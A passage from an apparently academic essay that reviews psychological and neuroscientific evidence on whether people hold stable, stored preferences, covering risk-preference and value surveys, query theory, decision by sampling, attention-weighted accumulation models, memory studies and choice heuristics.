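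Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common. Its retest correlation was 0.85, which is high for a psychological measure. But the score reflects what people said about themselves, and it explained little or none of their behavior in the choice tasks. The correlation between questionnaires and choice tasks averaged only 0.06. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found correlations of about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure.

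Even a perfectly stable risk preference need not be part of a value module. The planning agent at lunchtime could be cautious because of the numbers in its value table or because its planner gives too much weight to small chances of failure. Either would make it avoid gambles for years.

### Why the questionnaires are steadier than the choices

One explanation is that choice tasks are noisy measures of a stable preference. They present unfamiliar problems, and people who are tired or bad with numbers make mistakes. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that most such tasks misclassify random choices as a liking for risk. People answering a questionnaire can instead draw on years of experience.

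Noise also limits how well two measures can agree, and researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the average figures from Basel and Berlin, this gives:

0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

That is still far too low for two measures of the same thing. Frey and colleagues made this correction for each pair of measures, and the gap between choice tasks and self-reports remained. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. In the balloon task, people earn more by pumping up a simulated balloon but lose the money if it bursts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence* pooled 220 studies of this task with 51,932 participants and found a fairly stable retest correlation of 0.54, but little or no agreement with other measures of risk-taking.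 So noise helps explain why choices are unstable, but not why they disagree with questionnaires.

Another explanation is that questionnaires capture a self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as cautious can report this every year, whatever actually drives her choices. However, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew them, compared with only about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reports also predicted drug use and financial security better than tasks did. A self-image that matches what other people see and predicts such outcomes is at least partly accurate. But it could accurately summarise past behaviour without having caused it.

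The choice tasks may also give conflicting results because people construct a different preference for each one. Pedroni (2017) compared several methods of measuring risk preference and found that people did not consistently use the same decision strategy across them. This resembles the preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets. Constructed preferences would also explain why combining several lottery tasks into one score did little to improve stability in the Basel and Berlin data, since averaging removes random errors but can't recover a stored preference that the tasks never measured.

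### Personal values in Schwartz's scheme

Most research on personal values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as stimulation and security, opposite each other. One of his questionnaires describes imaginary people, such as someone to whom success is very important, and asks respondents how similar they are to each.

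Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured nine of the ten values. They compared each person's ranking of these values at the start and at the end. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, and it was above 0.70 for half the participants. Baby boomers' rankings were the most stable, at 0.64, and millennials' were the least, at 0.48.

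Part of this stability comes from a ranking of values that nearly everyone shares. Most people put benevolence well above power, so even two strangers' rankings would be somewhat alike. Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel separated out this shared part in a three-year study of teenagers, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*. The correlation over time fell from 0.66 to 0.45, so what was distinctive in each teenager's ranking was only moderately stable.

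The Dutch data also show how well people kept their places relative to others on each personal value. The average correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If personal values were steadily drifting, the correlation should have fallen much further over the extra eleven years. Most of the shortfall from 1 was already there after a year, which suggests that much of it is measurement error. If the whole one-year shortfall were measurement error, the underlying correlation over twelve years would be about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. That is an upper estimate, because some people really change in a year.

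People hold on to some personal values more firmly than others. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Personal values had an average retest correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for personality traits. When the correlation was estimated at different levels of importance, the figure for power through wealth was 0.92 near the top of the range and 0.25 near the bottom. Most other values followed the same pattern, although benevolence and security did not clearly do so. If the mind does store a list of personal values, it may hold only the top few firmly and the rest vaguely.

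### Change with age and events

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels. One covered 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and the other covered 19,566 members of the general public over 26 years. Average personal values kept changing until about the age of 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. The larger panel used questions written for a different scheme, so they only approximately match Schwartz's categories.

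Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found that values changed by about a third of a standard deviation on average. War and terrorism were associated with a change of 0.94 standard deviations in the importance of security, conformity and tradition, and regional economic upheaval with a change of 0.79, but the first figure comes from only three samples and the second from two. The overall average is a poor measure of how events affect values, because the analysis counts the passing of time as an event, and time alone was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46. The studies also differ so much that Pop and David advise against treating the average as a global effect.

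### Do personal values predict behaviour?

Stable personal values matter to the search for a value module only if they influence people's choices. People who care most about something seem to act on it more consistently. Lake and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the importance people gave to tradition with their related behaviour two years later. The correlation was 0.66 among people who rated tradition near the top of the range and 0.20 among those near the bottom. The link between values and behaviour also differs from one value to another. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* reports correlations with behaviour of 0.79 for achievement and 0.07 for freedom to decide one's own actions.

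Much of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do, so the same self-image could shape their answers about both their values and their behaviour. According to *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, the link between personal values and behaviour is weak or even absent when the behaviour is not self-reported.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, suggest why single acts might be hard to predict. They distinguish the lasting importance of a personal value from its importance at a given moment, which also depends on the situation. Someone who cares a lot about helping others will not always help, but will be quick to notice when somebody needs it. This fits the idea that people have a stored set of personal values,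 but without fixed weights that settle what they want.

### What twins add

Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their personal values than other twins, that suggests a genetic influence. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed the published twin studies and found this pattern for most personal values. Where the genetic influence was statistically significant, it accounted for 24.5% to 85.7% of the differences between people. The family environment that twins share generally mattered less. *The winding roads to adulthood* attributes about half of the differences in risk-taking among young adults to genes.

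So the question and the setting do not explain all of these differences. The differences could still arise without an inherited list of wants. For example, identical twins might share a bodily reaction to heights, and each might reason from it to the same dislike of climbing.

### Stable answers without a stored preference

Suppose a survey asks Ana every year how willing she is to take risks, from 0 to 10. She has no stored answer, so she thinks of the last ten memorable occasions when she could have taken a risk and counts how often she did. She had no settled taste for risk on those occasions either. She went along with her friends, who are keen climbers, so she took the risk seven times out of ten. Each year, a new memory replaces the oldest of the ten. If she keeps the same friends, the new memory has a 70% chance of being one in which she took the risk. Her answer then has a 58% chance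 of staying the same from one year to the next, and otherwise moves by one point.

Ben uses the same procedure, but his friends are cautious and he takes the risk only three times in ten. In a population split evenly between people like Ana and people like Ben, the retest correlation would be about 0.97 after one year. After ten years, when nobody is using any of the original memories, it would still be about 0.66, because everyone has kept the same kind of friends. That is about as high as the correlations found for real questionnaires after six months. Answers in the example are this stable even though people store memories of what they did rather than how much they like risk.

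Real people may do something similar. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports may be stable because people recall the same typical episodes from their lives when they answer different questions.

Changing Ana's surroundings is one way to tell the two possibilities apart. She could move to a town where her new friends are as cautious as Ben's. If she has a stored taste for risk, her answer should stay near 7, and she might look for climbers. If she answers by counting memories, her answer should fall by about 0.4 points a year until it reaches 3.

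Evidence on changed surroundings is mixed. In *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children's Values and Behavior*, Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson followed 15,008 schoolchildren and found that children's personal values tended to strengthen when their peers held the same ones. Pop and David found that emigration was associated with changes of only about a fifth of a standard deviation, smaller than those associated with the passing of time. But emigrants take their memories with them, and often their families. Gradual change is also hard to interpret, because a stored set of wants could itself change with experience.

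A quicker test would change only what comes to mind just before the question. Ana might reread her diary entries about the three times she turned back. If she answers by counting memories, her answer should drop at once and recover when other memories return, but if she is reporting a stored taste, it should not change.

Daily surveys come close to this test. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes a study of 2,266 people whose caution and patience changed from day to day with the number of COVID-19 patients entering hospital, even though averages for whole survey waves looked stable. Stored preferences could also explain this result. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes the view of the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that tastes stay fixed and people choose differently because their circumstances change. A rise in hospital admissions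 changes people's prospects, so it might make even someone with a fixed value table more careful. Rereading a diary doesn't change Ana's prospects, so this explanation would not work if her answer dropped.

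## How do memory, attention and perception produce a preference?

Counting remembered risks is one way Ana could answer without looking up a preference, and psychologists have described several others in enough detail to test. Only some of these need stored values as an input, so they have different implications for whether the mind has a value module.

### Asking questions in order

According to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan introduced in 2007, people decide what something is worth by silently asking themselves a series of questions. Someone valuing a mug might ask what is good about having it, and then what is good about having the money instead. People ask the questions one at a time, and the earlier ones bring more and richer answers to mind, because attention fades and the answers already in mind make competing ones harder to recall. Two people with identical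 memories could therefore name different prices if they asked the same questions in a different order.

Johnson and colleagues used query theory to explain the endowment effect, in which people usually ask more for something they own than others would pay for it. The standard explanation is loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. According to query theory, people who own a mug, for example, first think of reasons for having it, while non-owners first think of reasons for keeping their money.

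To check this, the researchers had people write down their thoughts in the order they occurred and scored the order:

score = 2 × (median position of thoughts against − median position of thoughts for) / number of thoughts

If Ana lists four points in the mug's favour and then four against it, the median positions are 2.5 and 6.5, which differ by 4, so her score is 2 × 4 / 8 = 1. The opposite order would give −1. Owners averaged 0.62 and non-owners 0.26, a difference in the predicted direction. But non-owners also tended to begin with the mug's good points, so the two groups did not simply ask opposite questions first.

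Changing the order of the questions provides better evidence. When the researchers told people to start with the question the other group would normally ask first, the endowment effect shrank or disappeared. Changing the order could also create a similar price gap when nobody owned anything. Loss aversion predicts neither result, because the order of the questions doesn't change what anyone stands to lose.

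However, owners may ask for more than buyers offer even when both value the item equally. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, found that owning an item did not change people's beliefs about its quality or the right market price. They suggest that people want a good deal. If similar mugs sell for between $4 and $8, an owner may hold out for $7 while a buyer offers $5, even if both would enjoy the mug equally. This does not clearly explain why the order of the questions would matter, unless the order also affects what people regard as a good deal.

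### Judging an amount by its rank

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, drop the idea of stable inner scales of value. They start from the finding that people are good at telling two stimuli apart but bad at judging the size of either one. They propose that money works the same way. A person who meets an amount recalls some others, either from the present situation or from the past, and counts how many of them it beats. Its subjective value is its relative rank:

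r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of amounts in the comparison, including the new one, and R is the new amount's position counting up from the smallest. The result runs from 0 for the worst amount to 1 for the best.

Suppose Ana gets a $50 refund. If she has been buying lunches and recalls $5, $10, $20 and $80, then $50 is larger than three of the four amounts, so its relative rank is r = 3/4 = 0.75. If she has been paying rent and recalls $40, $200, $500 and $1,000, it is larger than only one, so r = 1/4 = 0.25. The same sum feels large one day and small the next, although she has no scale of value that could have changed. Stewart (2019) explains that she doesn't need to work out ranks either, because someone who just counts how often each amount is the larger one in a comparison will behave as if its value were its rank.

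The theory's main attraction is that it explains some well-known patterns in choice by the amounts people meet in daily life. Stewart and colleagues took a random sample of a year's payments into accounts at a large British bank and found many small sums and few large ones. If memory has the same mix, each extra pound raises an amount's rank by less than the one before. Suppose someone recalls ten sums that double each time, from $5 up to $2,560. A gain of $500 is larger than seven of them and a gain of $1,000 is larger than eight, so doubling the money raises its value only from 0.7 to 0.8. Economists usually assume this flattening in the utility function rather than explaining it.

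Small sums made up a larger share of payments out of the accounts than of payments in, because people receive a salary in one large payment and spend it in many smaller ones. A $100 loss therefore ranks higher among losses than a $100 gain does among gains, which would explain why losses seem to weigh more than equal gains.

Stewart and colleagues treated probability in the same way. They asked 40 people to put numbers on 71 phrases such as "little chance", then counted how often the phrases appear in a collection of about 100 million words of English. Phrases for very low and very high probabilities were much more common than phrases for middling ones, so a rise from 0% to 10% overtakes many more remembered probabilities than a rise from 40% to 50%. The resulting curve gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Its shape parameter was 0.59, compared with 0.56, 0.61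 and 0.71 in three earlier studies of real choices between gambles.

These matches are impressive but indirect, because a person with a fixed, curved scale of value would make the same choices. Researchers can test between the two accounts by changing the amounts people have recently seen and checking whether their valuations shift. Ungemach et al. reported such shifts in *How Incidental Values From the Environment*. In one study, people saw some prices before choosing between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. One group saw £0.19 and £3.80, which lie outside the two prizes and so don't change how far apart they rank. The other saw £0.74 and £1.07, which lie between the prizes and so rank £1.50 further above £0.50. The groups chose differently, but the difference might have arisen without any ranking, because £1.50 was also the top of the range for the second group and well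 below the top for the first.

*A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* kept the range of sums the same for everyone. Participants made 60 practice choices involving mostly small or mostly large sums, then all made the same six test choices. According to the theory, people who have seen mostly small sums should find the bigger prizes more impressive and take more risks to win them. Among the 728 people analysed, those who had seen mostly small sums took the riskier option 45.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for those who had seen mostly large sums. The data favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. The same paper reports that Stewart's research group had already withdrawn its claim that some earlier experiments supported the theory, after finding that the statistical models used to analyse them gave unreliable estimates.

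The wording of the choice mattered much more than the practice. Some participants saw the options described as gambles, and others saw them described as online jobs that might not pay. People with little experience of such jobs chose the risky option about 29% of the time in the gamble version and about 62% of the time in the job version. The mention of jobs may have brought different memories to mind, or people may have thought they could improve their chances of payment by working carefully.

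Decision by sampling could still be right despite this test if people compare amounts only with long-term memories, which an hour or a few minutes of practice would barely change. But the theory would then lose much of what made it distinctive. If the sample comes from a lifetime of prices, the ranks would barely change either, and they would work much like a stored scale.

### How noisy evidence becomes a choice

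An evidence accumulation model describes what happens between considering two options and picking one. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives the basic version, which researchers developed for perceptual judgments such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. The model in that paper updates a running balance of evidence, x, at each small step in time:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + A + W

The balance starts at 0. A is the average push towards one option, and W is random noise, different at every step. The person chooses one option when the balance reaches an upper limit and the other when it reaches a lower limit.

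For a choice between snacks, A is proportional to the difference in their subjective values. The table shows the model's predictions with limits at +1 and −1. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) fitted the other settings to the snack choices of students who had rated each snack from −10 to 10.

| Difference in rating | Chance of choosing the better snack | Average time to decide |
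|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 2.3 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 1.9 seconds |
| 5 | 99% | 1.0 seconds |

The chances match the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, which described random error in reading a stored value. The accumulation model also offers an explanation of where the error comes from and correctly predicts that choices between similarly valued options take longer.

The model doesn't explain where the values come from. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, point out that theories of this type differ in what they count as evidence. Their own model accumulates the results of comparisons between single features, such as two prices, so it needs no overall value for either option. Accumulation also isn't specific to wants, given its origin in perception.

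### Does looking at something make it more attractive?

Krajbich and colleagues added attention to the model. They asked 39 students, who had not eaten for three hours, to rate 70 snacks and then make 100 choices between pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. At the end, each student ate the snack from one randomly selected choice. In the model, the snack that a person is not looking at counts for less. While the person looks left, the balance changes by

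x(t) = x(t − 1) + d(r_left − θ × r_right) + ε

and while the person looks right, it changes by

x(t) = x(t − 1) + d(θ × r_left − r_right) + ε

Here r_left and r_right are the ratings, d sets the speed, ε is noise, and θ is the weight of the snack the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference. The best fit was 0.3, so the unattended snack counted for only 30% of its rating.

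If both snacks have a rating of 5, the balance moves towards the left snack at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5, multiplied by d, while Ana looks left. It moves back at the same rate when she looks right. If the left snack is a 4 and the right one a 6, the balance still moves towards the worse snack while she looks left, at a rate of 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.2, again multiplied by d. The balance moves towards the better snack while she looks at the worse one only if the gap is large, such as 2 against 8.

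The students' choices followed this pattern. They picked the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time and tended to choose whichever one they had looked at last or for longer. Students who looked left first more often chose the left snack more often. Krajbich and colleagues warned that their data could not prove looking caused the choices, since people might look longer at what they already favour. Other experiments suggested that looking does affect choice. In 2008 Armel and Rangel found that people offered more for appetising items when they had longer to consider them, and less for unpleasant ones.

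Krajbich has since helped to show that the model is wrong in some respects. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two of its predictions on data from several snack experiments and found neither predicted pattern. The first was that the last look should matter more when both snacks are good, because looking multiplies value. With θ at 0.3, its effect should be four times as large between two snacks rated 8 as between two rated 2. The second was that when people choose a snack they had rated lower, they should have spent extra time looking at it, since otherwise it would rarely have been chosen.

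In another model, looking has no influence on the choice. The person decides, moves their eyes to the chosen snack, and presses the key a moment later. This explains why the last look usually matches the choice, and why people look even more towards the chosen snack just after pressing the key. But the model underestimates how well the length of the first look predicts the choice. A combination of the two models didn't fit all the data either.

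Looking at an option probably does influence choice, but less than the original model implies. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which directing people's attention to one option typically moved their choices only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split, whereas a one-point difference in rating moves the predicted choice by 23 percentage points. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* provides some brain evidence for a real influence, reporting that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value.

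### Training people to prefer a snack without rewarding them

The effects of attention can also outlast the choice. In cue-approach training, which Tom Schonberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, people watch pictures of snacks appear one at a time. A tone accompanies some of the pictures, and people must press a button as fast as they can when they hear it. They get no reward for pressing and learn nothing new about the snacks. Later, when they choose between two snacks they had valued about equally, they tend to pick the one that came with the tone. After prolonged training, the effect lasted at least two months.

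Tom Salomon, Schonberg and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on ten samples with a total of 255 people. It worked for faces and abstract patterns as well as snacks, and the effect lasted for one to six months. It did not work for unpleasant images. If the training simply taught people to choose anything they had pressed a button for, it should have worked for those too.

These results are hard to explain if a value table changes only when a person learns something about rewards or when their needs change. They are equally hard to explain if people make up each preference from scratch, because something in memory must carry the effect over those months. It could be a higher stored value for the snack, or it could be a habit of noticing it, since eye-tracking in Schonberg's study showed that people looked more at the snacks they had trained on.

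### Choosing with damaged or incomplete memories

If people build preferences from memories, damage to memory should disturb even simple choices between familiar things. The hippocampus is essential for remembering past events. In 2017 Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues compared 31 epilepsy patients who had hippocampal damage with 30 patients whose epilepsy began elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between two candy bars at a time and, as a control, picked the larger of two numbers. The patients with hippocampal damage contradicted themselves more often than the other groups when choosing candy bars, but not when comparing numbers, and those who had lost more tissue were more inconsistent. In 2019 Akram Bakkour and colleagues also found that people with hippocampal damage made slower and more random choices.

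So the hippocampus contributes to ordinary preferences, and a general difficulty with comparing things does not explain the result. But we can't tell from this result what the hippocampus supplies. Patients might be unable to recall the experiences other people use to build a preference, or their values might be stored but no longer reliably retrievable.

*Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (Le Duc, Butler and colleagues, 2025) separated learning what things are worth from using that knowledge. Eight people with hippocampal damage and 25 without it learned which pictures won points and which lost them. By the end of training, both groups knew the pictures equally well. They then saw the pictures in pairs and decided whether to approach or avoid each pair. The groups behaved alike when both pictures won points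 or both lost them. When a pair had one of each, approaching it brought an even chance of winning or losing points. The people with hippocampal damage approached these mixed pairs more often than the others did.

In an evidence accumulation model, the difference came from the decision process. On mixed pairs, the patients started closer to approaching, needed less evidence before deciding, and built up evidence for avoiding more slowly. They had kept what they learned about each picture, but the way they weighed a good one against a bad one had changed. The patient group was small, though, and the values were only points in a game, learned minutes earlier.

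People with healthy brains also choose differently when they can't remember all their options. Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, review five studies built on one task. Participants learn where on a screen various snacks are, do something else for a while, and then choose between two locations without seeing what is there. When they can recall only one of the two snacks, they should take it if it is better than average and otherwise gamble on the forgotten one. Instead, they often take the remembered snack even when it is somewhat worse than average, and reject it only when they really dislike it. People who could see the snacks while choosing did not show this bias.

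A belief about memory partly explains the memory bias. *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions* replicated the bias with a large average effect. People who believed more strongly that they remember good snacks better also showed more of the bias, as if they reasoned that a snack they had forgotten couldn't have been very good. Someone with a perfectly stable value table could reason like that. They would misjudge what is at the other location, but how much they like each snack wouldn't change.

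*Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making* (Vaidya, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) separated remembering something about an option from merely finding it familiar. Participants saw 256 photographs of scenes, half of them once and half three times, each in one corner of a grid. The researchers then linked the corners to different chances of winning, from 10% to 90%. For each photograph, participants could take $2 for certain or bet on winning $5, at odds set by the corner where it had appeared. How often a photograph had appeared was unrelated to its odds.

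In the first experiment, the 44 people included in the analysis bet more on photographs that felt familiar, even new ones that they wrongly thought they had seen before. Familiarity and the memory of a high-paying corner strengthened each other's effects, although Vaidya and colleagues had expected familiarity to matter less once people recalled the right corner.

Participants also tended to assign the photographs they had seen more often to corners with better odds. So although this preference looks like it comes from a feeling rather than from what the option offers, familiarity may have made participants more optimistic about winning without changing how much they wanted $5. In the terms of the planning agent, it may have changed a probability in the world model but not the value table.

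### Predicting liking from colours and nutrients

People can like a painting the first time they see it, so they can't always be looking up a value they stored for it earlier. In 2021 Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues predicted how much people would like works of art from a weighted sum of the images' features, some simple and some more complex, such as how abstract a picture is. Weights estimated from some people also helped predict other people's ratings. Similar features emerged in an artificial neural network trained only to recognise objects, so a system can extract much of what it needs to judge art without being trained to judge it.

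A similar result holds for food. In 2017 Shinsuke Suzuki, Logan Cross and John O'Doherty found that people's beliefs about the protein, fat, carbohydrates and vitamins in a food predicted how much they valued it. Suppose Ana gives protein a weight of 3 and carbohydrates a weight of 1. If she believes that a new snack bar has 2 units of protein and 4 of carbohydrates, its value to her is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. If she then reads on the label that it has only 1 unit of protein, its value drops to 7 at once, although she wants protein as much as before.

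Evaluation may therefore begin as soon as a person perceives an object's features, before they have a view of the whole object. A good prediction doesn't prove that the brain adds up features, since a stored liking for each familiar food would also correlate with its nutrients. The brain can't have a stored liking for every novel object, but it could still store a weight for each feature. Krajbich and colleagues similarly suggest that when people evaluate snacks, the brain picks out features one after another, retrieves a learned value for each, and adds up the values.

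### Do these processes feed a value component or replace it?

Memory, attention and perception might supply information to a component that holds what a person wants, or they might produce preferences without one. Most of the findings fit both possibilities. A person with a stored value for every option would still choose erratically if brain damage made those values hard to retrieve, and would still name different prices if she added up only the reasons she had just recalled. Someone who constructed every preference afresh would do the same. The attention model takes subjective values as input, but these are ratings that people gave earlier in the session, and they may have constructed them on the spot.

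In the preregistered test, recently seen amounts had no detectable effect on later choices when the range was held constant. Such an effect would have been strong evidence for replacement, because a stored scale should not change with every batch of prices. None of the other findings fits only replacement.

Two findings fit the idea of a value component better. First, directing people's gaze changes their choices only slightly, whereas their earlier ratings predict those choices well, which would be surprising if attention largely created preferences. Second, the patients in Le Duc's experiment handled pairs of two good or two bad pictures normally but weighed mixed pairs differently, as one would expect if the worth of each picture is stored apart from the process that combines these values. A theory without stored values would need another explanation for why the damage affected only the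 mixed pairs.

The findings on art rule out a value component that lists a finished value for every possible option. The mind could still have a smaller store that holds how much a person cares about certain features or outcomes, which other processes use to work out the value of a particular painting or snack.

Even the theories meant to replace stored values seem to depend on wants the person already has. In query theory, "it keeps coffee hot" is a reason for having a mug only if the person wants hot coffee. In decision by sampling, ranking $50 above $20 makes it more attractive only if the person would rather have more money than less. Neither theory explains where these wants come from. The wants may be too simple to amount to a value module, and they need not all be in one place, but memory and attention alone do not supply them.

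## Can people choose without a common scale of value?

The wants that memory and attention draw on could be measured on one scale or on several. Someone may want hot coffee, more money and a quiet afternoon without a single measure of how much each is worth relative to the others. If people do have such a measure, or common currency, they have a counterpart to the planning agent's value table. Otherwise, their wants might still be stored, but more like a set of separate lists.

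### Why a single scale seems necessary

An old argument for a common currency of value is that people could not otherwise cope with so many trade-offs. Ana trades food against rest at lunch, money against time on the way home, and safety against speed on her bicycle. Suppose she cares about 20 kinds of goods. Without a common currency, she needs an exchange rate for every pair, or 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 rates. A common currency reduces this to 20 numbers, one for each kind of good. If the canteen's cooking gets worse, she then revises one number instead of 19 rates.

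Learning theory also suggests that people use a common scale of value. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, an agent learns how much total reward an action brings, and it can't add nourishment to safety unless both are measured in the same units. Sripada cites evidence that such algorithms describe how people direct attention, select actions and manage working memory. Successful models of choices between products such as cars also add up advantages in cost, safety and style. Brain scans provide further support, since activity in some regions varies with the subjective value of many different goods.

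The argument from trade-offs shows only that a common scale of value would be useful to a mind that made many trade-offs consistently. People may not do that. Hayden and Niv give the example of a shopper who spends a long time choosing a brand of tuna, although her time, at her wage, is worth far more than she could save. If she could compare time and money on the same scale, she should have chosen in a few seconds.

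### Can anyone measure value apart from choice?

Hayden and Niv define value strictly, as a single number for what an item is worth, comparable across all goods and independent of the alternatives. Their case against this common currency has three premises. The first is that nobody can measure the number separately from what people choose. Researchers infer it from choices, but choices also depend on where people look and whether they tend to press the same button twice.

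Cue-approach training made people favour certain snacks for months without changing the snacks themselves. If the snacks' value rose, then "value" seems to be just another word for what people choose, and it doesn't explain their choices. If their value didn't rise, researchers need a way to measure value that doesn't rely on choice.

Recording from the brain doesn't solve this, because even nerve cells whose firing followed inferred value perfectly might represent either value or preference. To find out which, researchers would need a case in which the two differ, but they have no independent measure for identifying one. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no outside frame of reference.

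Hayden and Niv suggest a partial solution to this problem. If cells represent amounts of value, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should match their response to one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never encountered that combination. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test. The proposal also limits their first premise, because it shows that a theory of value can make testable predictions even if value cannot be observed directly.

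### Choosing on one feature at a time

The second premise is that people can choose well by rules of thumb, or heuristics, that involve no overall value. Someone looking for an apartment could combine price, size and neighbourhood into one score for each apartment, or she could pick the feature she cares about most and take the apartment that does best on it. When researchers let people decide which information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which is an awkward way to build a score for each option.

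The best-known rule of this kind for gambles comes from Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*. For two gambles that can only win money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest possible gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, rounded to a convenient figure, take the gamble with the larger minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
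3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The rule accounts for a pattern that conflicts with utility theory. In one experiment, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × U(4,000) and the second requires it to be less, so no value table fits both.

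A person using the priority heuristic can make both choices without multiplying a probability by a value. The first choice ends at step 1 because the minimum gains, 3,000 and 0, differ by far more than the cut-off of 500. In the second pair, both minimum gains are 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide the matter. The person therefore picks the option with the larger top prize, 4,000.

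The rule can also make people's preferences circular. Suppose there are five bets. Bet A offers a 30% chance of $5.00, and each bet after it pays 25 cents less but has a chance 4 points higher, so bet E offers a 46% chance of $4.00. Neighbouring bets differ too little in their chances, so people choose by the prize and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chances of A and E differ by 16 points, so people prefer E to A. These preferences can't come from a fixed value for each bet, because A's value would have to be higher than itself.

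People sometimes choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky (1969) showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that they do so consistently and predictably under the right conditions. For one set of five gambles, Brandstätter and colleagues found that their heuristic matched the majority's choice in nine of the ten pairs, including those that formed the circle.

Later tests have counted against the priority heuristic as a general account of risky choice. Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) describe several in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*. The heuristic did poorly on gambles with three outcomes. Prospect theory, which assigns each gamble a value after adjusting its gains, losses and probabilities, often did better on pairs of gambles chosen because the two accounts predict different choices. How quickly people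 choose depends on whether the remaining reasons agree with the first decisive one, which it shouldn't if people stop at that reason. Fisher and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people decided whether to repeat a gamble after winning or losing, and found that people took more risks than an extended version of the heuristic predicted.

Brandstätter and colleagues did not intend the rule for easy choices, in which one gamble is far better on average. In such choices, people seem to let a strength on one feature make up for a weakness on another, though this need not take much calculation. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that simple shortcuts, such as giving every outcome equal weight, predicted easy choices well. It also cites a study in which people thought aloud as they chose. They often picked the gamble with the highest average payout,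 but rarely by calculating it.

Elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, handles larger sets of options. *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first drops every hotel with fewer than three stars, then compares walking distance from the beach, then guest reviews, until one hotel is left. A two-star hotel on the beach with perfect reviews is dropped at the first step, because its location and reviews can't make up for the missing star.

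Choices that seem to come from a utility function may have another source. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) showed this for a rule that finds the feature on which two options differ most and picks the option that is better on that feature. Critics object that the rule fails for goods of different kinds. To find the feature with the largest difference, a person has to compare a difference in price with a difference in, say, comfort, and that seems to require the common scale that the rule was supposed to avoid.

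Heuristics also depend on wants. The traveller has to know that more stars are better, that three are enough, and that comfort comes before the beach. Someone else could use this ordered list with cut-offs to choose a hotel for her in another country, so the list could pass the test of transfer even though it fails the test of a common format. Hayden and Niv's second premise is therefore a stronger argument against a currency than against a separate store of wants.

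### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Their third premise is that an agent can learn a policy directly. In policy-gradient methods, the agent keeps a weight for each action, and the chance of taking an action is proportional to exp(weight). After each reward R, the weights change a little:

weight of the action taken: add α × R × (1 − π)

weight of every other action: subtract α × R × π

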